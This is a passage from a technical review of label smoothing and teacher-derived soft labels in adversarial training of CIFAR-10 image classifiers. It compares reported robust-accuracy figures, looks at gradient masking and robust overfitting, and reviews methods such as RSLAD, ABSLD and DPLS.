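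Under AutoAttack, the gain peaks at 0.73 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.81 on the WideResNet, then shrinks as smoothing gets heavier. On the WideResNet, however, accuracy under PGD-10 keeps rising. The gap between its accuracy under the two attacks is 4.41 points without smoothing, 4.31 at a factor of 0.2 and 4.92 at 0.4. At 0.2, the whole gain under PGD-10 also appears under AutoAttack. At 0.4, PGD-10 shows a gain of 1.03 points but AutoAttack only 0.52, so about half of the PGD-10 gain is illusory. On the ResNet-18, the gap barely changes, from 5.07 to 5.30 points.

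The same effect is clearer under a longer attack on the ResNet-18. Pang and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps of size 2/255 with ten restarts, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the CW loss.

| Smoothing factor | PGD-1,000, cross-entropy | PGD-1,000, CW loss | SPSA, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.31 | 50.55 | 61.69 |
| 0.1 | 52.85 | 50.59 | 61.92 |
| 0.2 | 52.92 | 50.90 | 61.93 |
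| 0.3 | 53.02 | 50.85 | 61.79 |
| 0.4 | 52.96 | 50.44 | 61.53 |

A smoothing factor of 0.4 seems to raise robust accuracy by 0.65 points under the cross-entropy attack, but lowers it by 0.11 points under the CW attack. The cross-entropy attack overestimates robust accuracy relative to the CW attack by 1.76 points on the unsmoothed network and by 2.52 points at 0.4. On heavily smoothed networks, the overestimate reaches tens of points. Restarts do not reveal the problem here, since going from one to ten lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points at every factor with either loss.

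RayS doesn't use the logits, so their scale or shape can't distort its results. On the ResNet-18, it supports a gain of about 0.3 points at smoothing factors of 0.1 to 0.3 and almost none at 0.4. On the WideResNet, it is a weak attack that leaves about eight points more accuracy than AutoAttack, so its figures there are of little use. The same goes for SPSA.

Mild smoothing may do so little damage to the attack because its target logit gaps are close to those that adversarial training produces anyway. On ten classes, the target gap is 4.5 at α = 0.1, 3.7 at 0.2 and 2.8 at 0.4, and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues had an average gap of 3.66. A factor of 0.2 would therefore leave the gaps roughly unchanged, while 0.4 would compress them. This is an inference from two separate papers, since Pang and colleagues did not report logits.

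### Other networks and training methods

Pang and colleagues also tried smoothing together with Softplus, an activation function that replaces the sharp corner of ReLU with a smooth curve. They tested two forms of adversarial training that need less computation. Fast adversarial training uses a single attack step, and free adversarial training uses each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights.

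*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the ablation with a more modern recipe, TRADES plus a million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model. The next table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack for the comparisons from both papers in which only the smoothing factor changed, from 0 to 0.1.

| Training | Network | No smoothing | Factor 0.1 | Gain |
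|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 48.51 | 48.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19 | 52.74 | 0.55 |
| The same, with Softplus | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.70 | 53.01 | 0.31 |
| The same, with Softplus | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.64 | 53.66 | 0.02 |
| Fast adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.06 | 44.50 | 0.44 |
| Free adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 45.66 | 45.91 | 0.25 |
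| TRADES with synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.83 | 63.35 | 0.52 |

The gain nearly disappears on the largest network that Pang and colleagues tested, the WideResNet-34-20 with Softplus. Raising the smoothing factor to 0.2 on that network lowered accuracy from 53.66% to 53.39%. They concluded that the benefits of separate tricks do not simply add up, especially in large networks.

In Wang and colleagues' recipe, accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.27% at a smoothing factor of 0.2, 63.12% at 0.3 and 62.87% at 0.4, which is almost the same as the 62.83% without smoothing. Accuracy under PGD-40 was higher than under AutoAttack by 1.49 points without smoothing and by 1.1 to 1.3 points with it, so these results show no sign of an illusory gain. Smoothing also raised accuracy on unaltered images, from 90.40% to 91.12% at a factor of 0.1.

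Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, got a less favourable result. They added 500,000 web images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to CIFAR-10 and expected smoothing to compensate for the classifier's mistakes. They smoothed the labels of the original and extra images independently, saw no improvement in any setting, and left smoothing out of their final recipe. Averaging the network's weights during training gained 1.41 points without the extra images and 0.73 with them.

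### Chance and weight decay

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as most of the gains above. Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because images that both classify correctly or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only one of the networks is correct on n images, the standard error of the difference is about √n images. With 1,000 such images, that is 32 images, or 0.32 points, and the best gain on the ResNet-18, 0.73 points, would be a little over two standard errors. It is also the largest gain among the four values that Pang and colleagues tried, so it probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat.

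Training the same network with a different random seed adds further variation. Across five runs, Pang and colleagues reported a standard deviation in AutoAttack accuracy of 0.10 points for one TRADES network at ε = 8/255 and 0.24 for another at ε = 0.031. For plain adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues measured 0.23 under a similar set of attacks. Two single runs can therefore easily differ by 0.3 points by chance. Wang and colleagues measured a spread of only 0.12 in five runs with smoothing, so their gain of 0.52 is unlikely to come from the seed alone.

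All eight smoothed networks in Pang and colleagues' main ablation beat the unsmoothed ones under AutoAttack, but the four results for each architecture share one baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would lift all four. The seven comparisons at a factor of 0.1 are better evidence because each has its own baseline. All seven are positive, which would happen about once in 128 times if smoothing had no effect, and their average gain is a third of a point. However, Gowal and colleagues found no improvement, and researchers are more likely to publish a table for a trick that worked. A real gain of a few tenths of a point is still the most plausible explanation.

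Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, has a far larger effect than label smoothing. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the AutoAttack accuracy of Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 from 46.43% to 52.19%, about seven times the best gain from smoothing. Among the 21 published methods whose settings they listed, four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Other settings mattered too. With Softplus and a smoothing factor of 0.1, changing how the network normalised its activations while generating the adversarial training examples moved AutoAttack accuracy by 0.80 points.

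The comparisons in the table all use a weight decay of 0.0005, so weight decay can't explain the gains. But differences in weight decay can easily distort comparisons between papers. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on a WideResNet-34-20 with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of the original 0.0002, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.59% to 54.39%. A new method with soft labels and the higher weight decay would beat the old TRADES figure by several points even if the soft labels did nothing.

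### Confidence matched to accuracy

Pang and colleagues suggested that smoothing improves the network's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Adversarially trained networks classify only 80% to 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, yet one-hot labels push them towards certainty. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the smoothed label gives the correct class a probability of 0.82, which is close to the accuracy these networks can achieve.

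The best smoothing factors fit this idea loosely. Pang and colleagues' networks, with accuracies of about 82% and 86% on unaltered images, did best at 0.2 or 0.3. Wang and colleagues' network reached about 91% and did best at 0.1, where the label assigns 0.91 to the correct class. But accuracy under AutoAttack often differs by less than 0.1 percentage points between neighbouring factors, so the best factor for each network is uncertain.

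There is also a difficulty with plain adversarial training, which applies the label to adversarial images. A network gets only about half of these right on the test set, and matching that rate would require α ≈ 0.56. Ma and colleagues found no gain under their margin decomposition attack with a smoothing parameter of 0.5. The explanation suits TRADES better, because there the label enters only through the loss on the unaltered image:

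$$\ell = \mathrm{CE}\big(z(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'),\,p(x)\big).$$

The second term, weighted by β, measures how far the output probabilities for the adversarial image x′ differ from those for x.

Before Pang and colleagues' ablation, two papers had varied the smoothing from image to image. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT* (customized adversarial training), argued that a one-hot label makes no sense for an image that the attack has pushed to the decision boundary, where the prediction must be far from certain. They smoothed each image's label according to how large a perturbation the image tolerates, which took almost no more computation than ordinary adversarial training. They also proposed a mixed loss to strengthen the network against CW attacks, which tend to show that smoothed networks are less robust than they appear.

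*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a similar rule, but to improve calibration. The method ranks the training images by how easily an attack can change their predictions and smooths the labels of the least robust ones most. To save computation, it normally ranks the images once, before training. This is evidence that robustness and calibration are related, but it does not show that calibrating a network makes it more robust.

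### A smoother loss surface

Another proposal is that soft labels make the loss smoother and therefore easier to optimise. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) makes this argument for networks trained against several types of perturbation at once. Label smoothing somewhat improved all four training strategies the paper compares. Label noise, which replaces some labels with wrong one-hot labels, helped less. The paper's explanation is that noise can't make the loss smoother.

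The mathematics gives this only partial support. In the logit gradient p_k − q_k, the label q_k is a constant, so it drops out of the second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_j} = p_k\big(\mathbf{1}[k=j]-p_j\big).$$

For given logits, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is the same for one-hot and smoothed labels. Smoothing can still affect the loss's curvature with respect to the pixels or weights in two ways. It changes the factors p_k − q_k, which multiply the curvature of each logit with respect to the pixels or weights, and it makes training produce a different network with different probabilities.

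The comparison with label noise doesn't settle the matter either, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. If training replaces each label with a random class with probability α at every step, the average loss for a fixed image is exactly the label-smoothing loss, and so just as smooth. Noise could still do worse because it makes the updates more erratic, or because the network memorises wrong labels that stay fixed throughout training.

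Soft labels, often from a teacher network, also reduce robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training. This can't explain much of the gain here, because Pang and colleagues reported each network at its best point in training, and Wang and colleagues' million synthetic images had already nearly eliminated the overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) states that the field still lacks a unified view of how smoothed labels improve the peak performance of adversarial training.

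### Smoothing in the leading recipes

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks use mild smoothing. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for ε = 8/255, the top network is from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. They trained it with TRADES, ten attack steps, 300 million synthetic images and a smoothing factor of 0.1. They followed Wang and colleagues' approach, including the smoothing, and tuned the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data.

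Five of the ten highest entries use networks trained with a label smoothing factor of 0.1. Two are by Bartoldson and colleagues and two by Wang and colleagues, whose best network has 70.69% robust accuracy. The fifth adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network after training. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the added operation, and the lower figure puts it in second place.

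Smoothing accounts for very little of this performance. Pang and colleagues' leaderboard entry, a TRADES network that scores 54.39%, uses no smoothing and differs from the original TRADES recipe only in weight decay. Wang and colleagues gained 0.52 points from smoothing, but more than seven from a larger network, longer training and 50 million synthetic images instead of one million. Gowal and colleagues reached 65.88% in 2020 without smoothing.

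According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 robust models on this leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, so the 2024 recipes are still the state of the art. Wang and colleagues' 2023 ablation appears to be the latest to isolate the effect of smoothing in such a recipe. It used a million synthetic images and a WideResNet-28-10, and whether the half-point effect holds with 300 million images and a much larger network is untested.

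## 2021–2026: Soft labels from a teacher or from the model itself

Uniform smoothing takes the same share of probability from the correct class of every image. Since 2020, researchers have also tried labels that vary by image, taken from a second network (the teacher) or from the training network's own predictions. Defensive distillation also used a teacher, but it did not train on adversarial examples. In full adversarial training, image-specific labels have raised accuracy under strong attacks by one to five points, compared with a few tenths of a point for uniform smoothing. Much of the benefit comes late in training, when ordinary adversarial training loses robustness.

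### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 reached 47.8% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and ended at 42.5% after 200 epochs.

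Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, followed individual test images through ten such training runs. Under PGD-20, 10.2% of the test images were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last, and 3.3% were robust only at the last, a net loss of 6.9 points. The final networks still correctly classified the clean versions of more than 95% of the images that lost robustness. Late training had therefore moved the decision boundary closer to most of these images without changing their clean predictions.

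The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early and keep the best checkpoint. According to *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), the drawback of early stopping is that robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images often peak at different times. Comparisons between methods also depend on which checkpoint is used, because a method that only prevents the decline in robust accuracy gains about five points at the last checkpoint and nothing at the best one.

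### Why one-hot labels may contribute

In adversarial training, a perturbed image keeps the label of the original. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on the perturbed version of an unclear cat picture. With a one-hot label, the gradient for the correct logit is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so training keeps raising the probability towards 1. If no features of the picture survive the perturbation, the network can only reach that confidence by memorising details of the picture. With a soft label that gives the cat class 0.4, the gradient for that logit is zero, so training no longer raises the probability.

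*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same problem as a form of label noise. The perturbation changes how probable each class is but leaves the label unchanged, so the label is partly wrong.

Uniform smoothing with α = 0.1 assigns the correct class a probability of 0.91 on every ten-class image, which is too low for an obvious aeroplane and too high for an unclear cat. A teacher model can assign 0.99 to the aeroplane and 0.4 to the cat, with most of the cat image's remaining 0.6 on "dog".

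### Labels from teachers and running averages

The usual way to add a teacher to adversarial training is the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(z(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x'),\,p(x')\big),$$

where x′ is the adversarial image, t(x′) the teacher's probabilities, p(x′) the student's and λ the teacher's weight. The KL term equals a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as the label, minus a constant. At temperature 1, the loss therefore amounts to training on

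$$q_k=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf 1[k=y]+\lambda\,t_k(x').$$

This is label smoothing with the teacher's probabilities in place of the uniform 1/K.

Learned smoothening (2021) uses two teachers, one adversarially trained and one ordinary, and also averages the student's weights during training. Averaging alone does not stop robust overfitting. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the robust accuracy of an averaged WideResNet-28-10 under PGD-40 also fell after the learning rate was cut. In the AutoAttack tests of *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, combining the teachers with averaging stopped robust overfitting only for some choices of when averaging starts and how quickly the average discounts old weights. A teacher with well-tuned settings was enough without averaging.

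Two other methods need no teacher. Self-adaptive training (2020) starts from the one-hot label and repeatedly mixes in the network's current prediction:

$$q \leftarrow m\,q + (1-m)\,p(x).$$

If m = 0.9 and the network keeps giving the correct class a probability of 0.4, the label for that class falls from 1 to about 0.61 after ten updates. Temporal ensembling (2021) keeps the same kind of running average but leaves the one-hot label in place and adds a penalty on the squared distance between the prediction for the adversarial image and the average.

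Robust soft-label distillation (RSLAD, 2021) drops the one-hot label completely. The student learns to reproduce t(x), the robust teacher's prediction for the unaltered image, on both x and x′. Annealed self-distillation replaces the teacher with a running average of the network's own weights and mixes the averaged network's softened probabilities with the one-hot label. During training, the averaged network's share of the mixture grows and the temperature falls. If the averaged network gives a wrong class the highest probability, its share is reduced for that image so that the correct class still ranks first in the mixed label.

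Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared three of these methods on a WideResNet-28-10. They attacked with PGD and with adaptive AutoAttack (A³), a faster relative of AutoAttack that chooses its starting points adaptively and stops attacking images that prove hard to fool. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

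| Training | Unaltered images | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.19 | 56.44 | 51.80 |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94 | 57.52 | 52.94 |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83 | 58.31 | 52.84 |
| Learned smoothening | 88.28 | 57.93 | 53.49 |

Self-adaptive training and learned smoothening gain slightly more under A³ than under PGD, so masking does not explain their gains of 1.1 and 1.7 points. Temporal ensembling gains 1.9 points under PGD but 1.0 under A³, so almost half of its PGD gain is illusory. These differences are approximate because the baseline figures match those of a 110-epoch run, while the other methods trained for 200 epochs.

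The gains look much larger when measured at the end of training. In another experiment by the same group, a plain adversarially trained network finished with 46.07% accuracy under A³, far below the 51.80% in the table. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that learned smoothening raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Those figures are probably from final checkpoints too, since a plain ResNet-18 in the same paper reached 47.8% at its best. If so, nearly all of the seven-point gain comes from preventing robust accuracy from declining late in training.

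Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best direct comparison for RSLAD in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with a larger TRADES network as the teacher, and kept the checkpoint with the best mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was 46.44% for plain adversarial training, 47.16% for uniform smoothing, 48.17% for TRADES and 51.25% for RSLAD. PGD-20 accuracy was higher than AutoAttack accuracy by 2.9 points for plain adversarial training and 2.75 for RSLAD, so there is no sign that RSLAD adds masking. Its 4.8-point gain over plain adversarial training includes some effect of the training schedule, because each baseline kept its original settings.

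### Features that classes share

The June 2025 cross-class paper offers a reason why soft labels help. It distinguishes features specific to one class from features shared by several, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels in a picture of a car also raise the logit for "truck". Training with one-hot labels penalises this, so once the network has learned the easy part of the task, it lowers the training loss further by relying less on wheels. But wheels still help to distinguish a car from the eight classes without them, so the network loses information that would help it classify new images.

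To measure this, the researchers multiplied each value in the last hidden layer by its weight for a class, which gives that feature's contribution to the class's logit. They averaged the contributions over the adversarial test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of classes. They then summed the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs to get the class attribution similarity (CAS).

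In adversarial training at ε = 8/255, CAS rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 at the end of training. At 16/255, CAS fell less, from 17.5 to 8.4, and robust accuracy fell by 3.2 points instead of 5.3. With a teacher, neither CAS nor robust accuracy changed much between the best and last checkpoints. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100, on Tiny ImageNet and in a vision transformer.

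The researchers also analysed a small model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight w₁, and each pair of classes shares one feature, with weight w₂. All features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present. Adversarial training with a weight penalty of strength r then gives

$$w_2=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{r}$$

or zero if this is negative, while w₁ stays positive for every ε below μ/2. Raising w₂ towards w₁ always makes the classifier more robust, so training discards something useful. With smoothing of strength β, the solution becomes

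$$w_2=\frac{\mu-(1-\beta)\big(2\varepsilon+\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}\big)}{r},$$

which is larger. For μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the shared features drop out at ε ≈ 0.36 with one-hot labels and at ε ≈ 0.41 with smoothed ones.

This result is nearly built into the model. The smoothed loss directly rewards higher logits for the wrong classes, and on an unaltered image only the shared features can raise them. The three classes are also interchangeable, so a teacher's label is the same as a uniform one. The model therefore can't explain why RSLAD gains several points while uniform smoothing gains less than one.

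The CAS measurements are correlations. A network that memorises its training images may lose shared features as a side effect, and separating cause from symptom would require an experiment that changes CAS directly. Masking is hard to assess because the researchers give robust accuracy without naming the test attack and report no separate check for masking. But Lee and Chung found under AutoAttack that some teachers prevent the late decline, so that part of the pattern is probably real.

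### Softer labels for some classes than for others

A network's robust accuracy varies widely between classes. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with plain adversarial training, averaged 46.44% under AutoAttack but only 16.8% on its worst class. In June 2025 they showed that the softness of each class's labels affects how large these differences are.

One ResNet-18 was trained with the same smoothing for every class (α ≈ 0.22), and another with sharper labels for the hard classes (α ≈ 0.06) and softer ones for the easy classes (α ≈ 0.39). With the class-specific labels, accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the two hardest classes, while the average stayed almost the same, at 52.12% and 52.36%. Sharper labels push the network to widen the logit gaps for a class further than softer labels do.

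Their method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), does this automatically. It builds on RSLAD and gives each class its own teacher temperature. After every epoch, it lowers the temperature for classes on which the student's loss is above average and raises it for the others. Each change is at most 0.1, and the temperatures are usually limited to between 0.5 and 5. The table compares percentage accuracy for ResNet-18 students. For CIFAR-100, "worst" means the worst tenth of the classes.

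| Dataset and attack | RSLAD, average | ABSLD, average | RSLAD, worst | ABSLD, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 54.00 | 54.50 | 28.5 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 51.25 | 50.25 | 25.5 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 31.19 | 32.44 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 26.46 | 25.39 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

Under PGD, ABSLD improves robust accuracy both on average and on the worst classes. Under AutoAttack, it lowers the average by about one point on each dataset and keeps about two thirds of the gain on the worst classes. On CIFAR-100, PGD overestimates average robust accuracy by 7.1 points with ABSLD and by 4.7 with RSLAD, as one would expect from a network trained on softer labels for many of its classes. The gain in fairness is still real, since the worst-class gain on CIFAR-10 is 5.5 points and a worst-class figure there has a standard error of about 1.5 points, with 1,000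 test images per class.

Varying the smoothing by class without a teacher raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.0% to 25.7% but lowered average accuracy from 47.16% to 46.09%. The small rise in average accuracy in the first experiment may therefore have been illusory, since that experiment used only PGD.

### When a more robust teacher makes a worse student

A robust teacher does not always help. Lee and Chung (May 2026) trace the failures to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and tested each network's best checkpoint on the training images under PGD-10. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 images. The number was 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, so whether an image is "unlearnable" depends on the network.

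To find out what a network learns from these images, they shuffled the labels among them and repeated plain adversarial training. The ResNet-18 still fitted them, with nearly 100% robust training accuracy, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with correct labels, including the late fall. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy dropped sharply. The network therefore memorises noise from the unlearnable images and learns almost nothing else from them, whatever their labels.

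A teacher's labels can prevent this memorisation if the teacher is uncertain about the same images. Lee and Chung measured uncertainty as entropy, which for ten classes ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to 2.3 (equal probabilities). One public teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 on these images, roughly that of a label with probability 0.993 on one class. Another averaged 1.882, roughly that of a label with 0.46 on one class and 0.06 on each of the others.

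They trained ResNet-18 students from both teachers with five distillation methods, which differ mainly in how they use the teacher's predictions. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training and how many points robust accuracy had fallen from its peak.

| Method | Confident teacher, final | Confident teacher, fall | Uncertain teacher, final | Uncertain teacher, fall |
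|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 8.04 | 49.62 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49 | 7.62 | 48.66 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 7.42 | 49.86 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 8.03 | 52.08 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 5.06 | 52.73 | 0.71 |

The confident teacher is more robust than the uncertain one, with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack against 57.71%, but its students finish 9.9 points lower on average. They lose an average of 7.2 points between their peak and final accuracy, about as much as Lee and Chung's plain adversarially trained networks, as one would expect if the teacher's labels are nearly one-hot. If the fall is similar under AutoAttack, adding each group's fall back to its final accuracy gives average peaks of about 48% for the confident teacher's students and 51% for the uncertain teacher's. The uncertain teacher would then raise the peak by about three points, and the other seven would come from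 preventing the late decline.

Masking accounts for some of the difference between the students. Under PGD-20 the uncertain teacher's students lead by 12.5 points. About a fifth of that lead disappears under AutoAttack, and the rest remains even under its targeted attacks and gradient-free search. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, but across 19 public teachers, entropy predicted student robustness with a correlation above 0.9. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict it. The leading network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, produced a student with 44.39% robust accuracy, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 55.47%.

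In Lee and Chung's theoretical model, with two classes and a two-layer student, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's output for the correct class is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. The student cannot detect the feature that identifies an unlearnable image, so its probability starts at 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the derivative is zero and the student does not learn from the image. If the teacher gives 1, the derivative is −0.5, and the student can reduce the loss only by fitting the noise in that image. They prove that this memorised noise later outweighs the genuine feature under attack.

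The proof constructs the student to be blind, so it can't show that real networks fail for this reason. An experiment with different perturbation bounds supports that explanation. At ε = 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable, and the students of four teachers scored within two percentage points of each other. At 8/255, 5,217 images were unlearnable, and the students' scores ranged from 41.85% to 55.47%.

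### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Lee and colleagues, including the three researchers behind AVmixup, reached a similar diagnosis without using a teacher. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network had misclassified them during training. Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below chance, while training on the 10,000 easiest gave 39.56%. Removing the 10,000 hardest from the full training set raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%.

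They also tested random labels on the 5,000 hardest images. Final accuracy under A³ was 45.67%, almost the same as the 46.07% with correct labels. Without those images it was 48.81%. Like Lee and Chung's test, this shows that the labels hardly matter, but it also shows that the images themselves reduce accuracy.

Removing images requires a cut-off, and the best one varies with the dataset and ε. Difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) avoids the cut-off. For the first 90 epochs it records how often the network misclassifies each unaltered image, and rescales this to a score s between 0 and 1. From then on, the label gives the correct class

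$$q_y = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s$$

and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5, so the easiest image keeps a one-hot label and the hardest gets smoothing of α ≈ 0.56. The average is only α ≈ 0.11.

The paper includes a theorem that the best smoothing is proportional to difficulty, but the proof does not establish this. The proof minimises a quantity that is linear in each image's label value, so the minimum lies at one of the limits on that value. Each image would then get either maximal smoothing or none, which is closer to removing images than to DPLS. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments. The table shows percentage accuracy for adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks at ε = 0.031, with uniform smoothing set to about the same average strength as DPLS on CIFAR-10. Pruning removes the hardest 10% of images.

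| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, A³ | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, A³ | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 56.44 | 51.80 | 31.82 | 27.36 | 52.88 | 35.20 |
| Pruning | 56.18 | 52.56 | 31.64 | 28.05 | 55.52 | 40.87 |
| Uniform smoothing | 57.20 | 51.99 | 32.26 | 27.67 | 66.20 | 38.44 |
| DPLS | 58.43 | 54.03 | 35.10 | 29.33 | 76.53 | 42.01 |

On CIFAR-10, DPLS gains 2.0 points under PGD and 2.2 under A³, so the gain is not a result of masking. Uniform smoothing gains 0.2 under A³, in line with earlier work. On CIFAR-100, the gain from DPLS shrinks from 3.3 points under PGD to 2.0 under A³. DPLS also adds less to stronger methods, about 0.55 points under A³ when combined with extra unlabelled images or with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small changes to its weights.

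Much of the gain from image-specific labels can still be illusory. On SVHN, DPLS raises accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD but by only 6.8 under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this gap resembles gradient masking. To reduce it, they used the soft labels only to update the weights and not in the inner attack, which can stall on a label the network has already fitted. They attribute the remaining gap to the combination of SVHN, PGD training and smoothing, and regard the gain under A³ as real.

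Most of that gain is probably real, but little of it depends on soft labels, since pruning alone reaches 40.87%, 1.1 points below DPLS. The one-hot network scores 17.7 points higher under PGD than under A³, so PGD training on SVHN masks gradients even without smoothing. With TRADES in place of PGD training, DPLS gains only 0.3 points under PGD and 1.6 under A³. PGD overestimates the first DPLS network's robust accuracy by more than 34 points, and a targeted attack with many restarts would help check the 42.01% figure.
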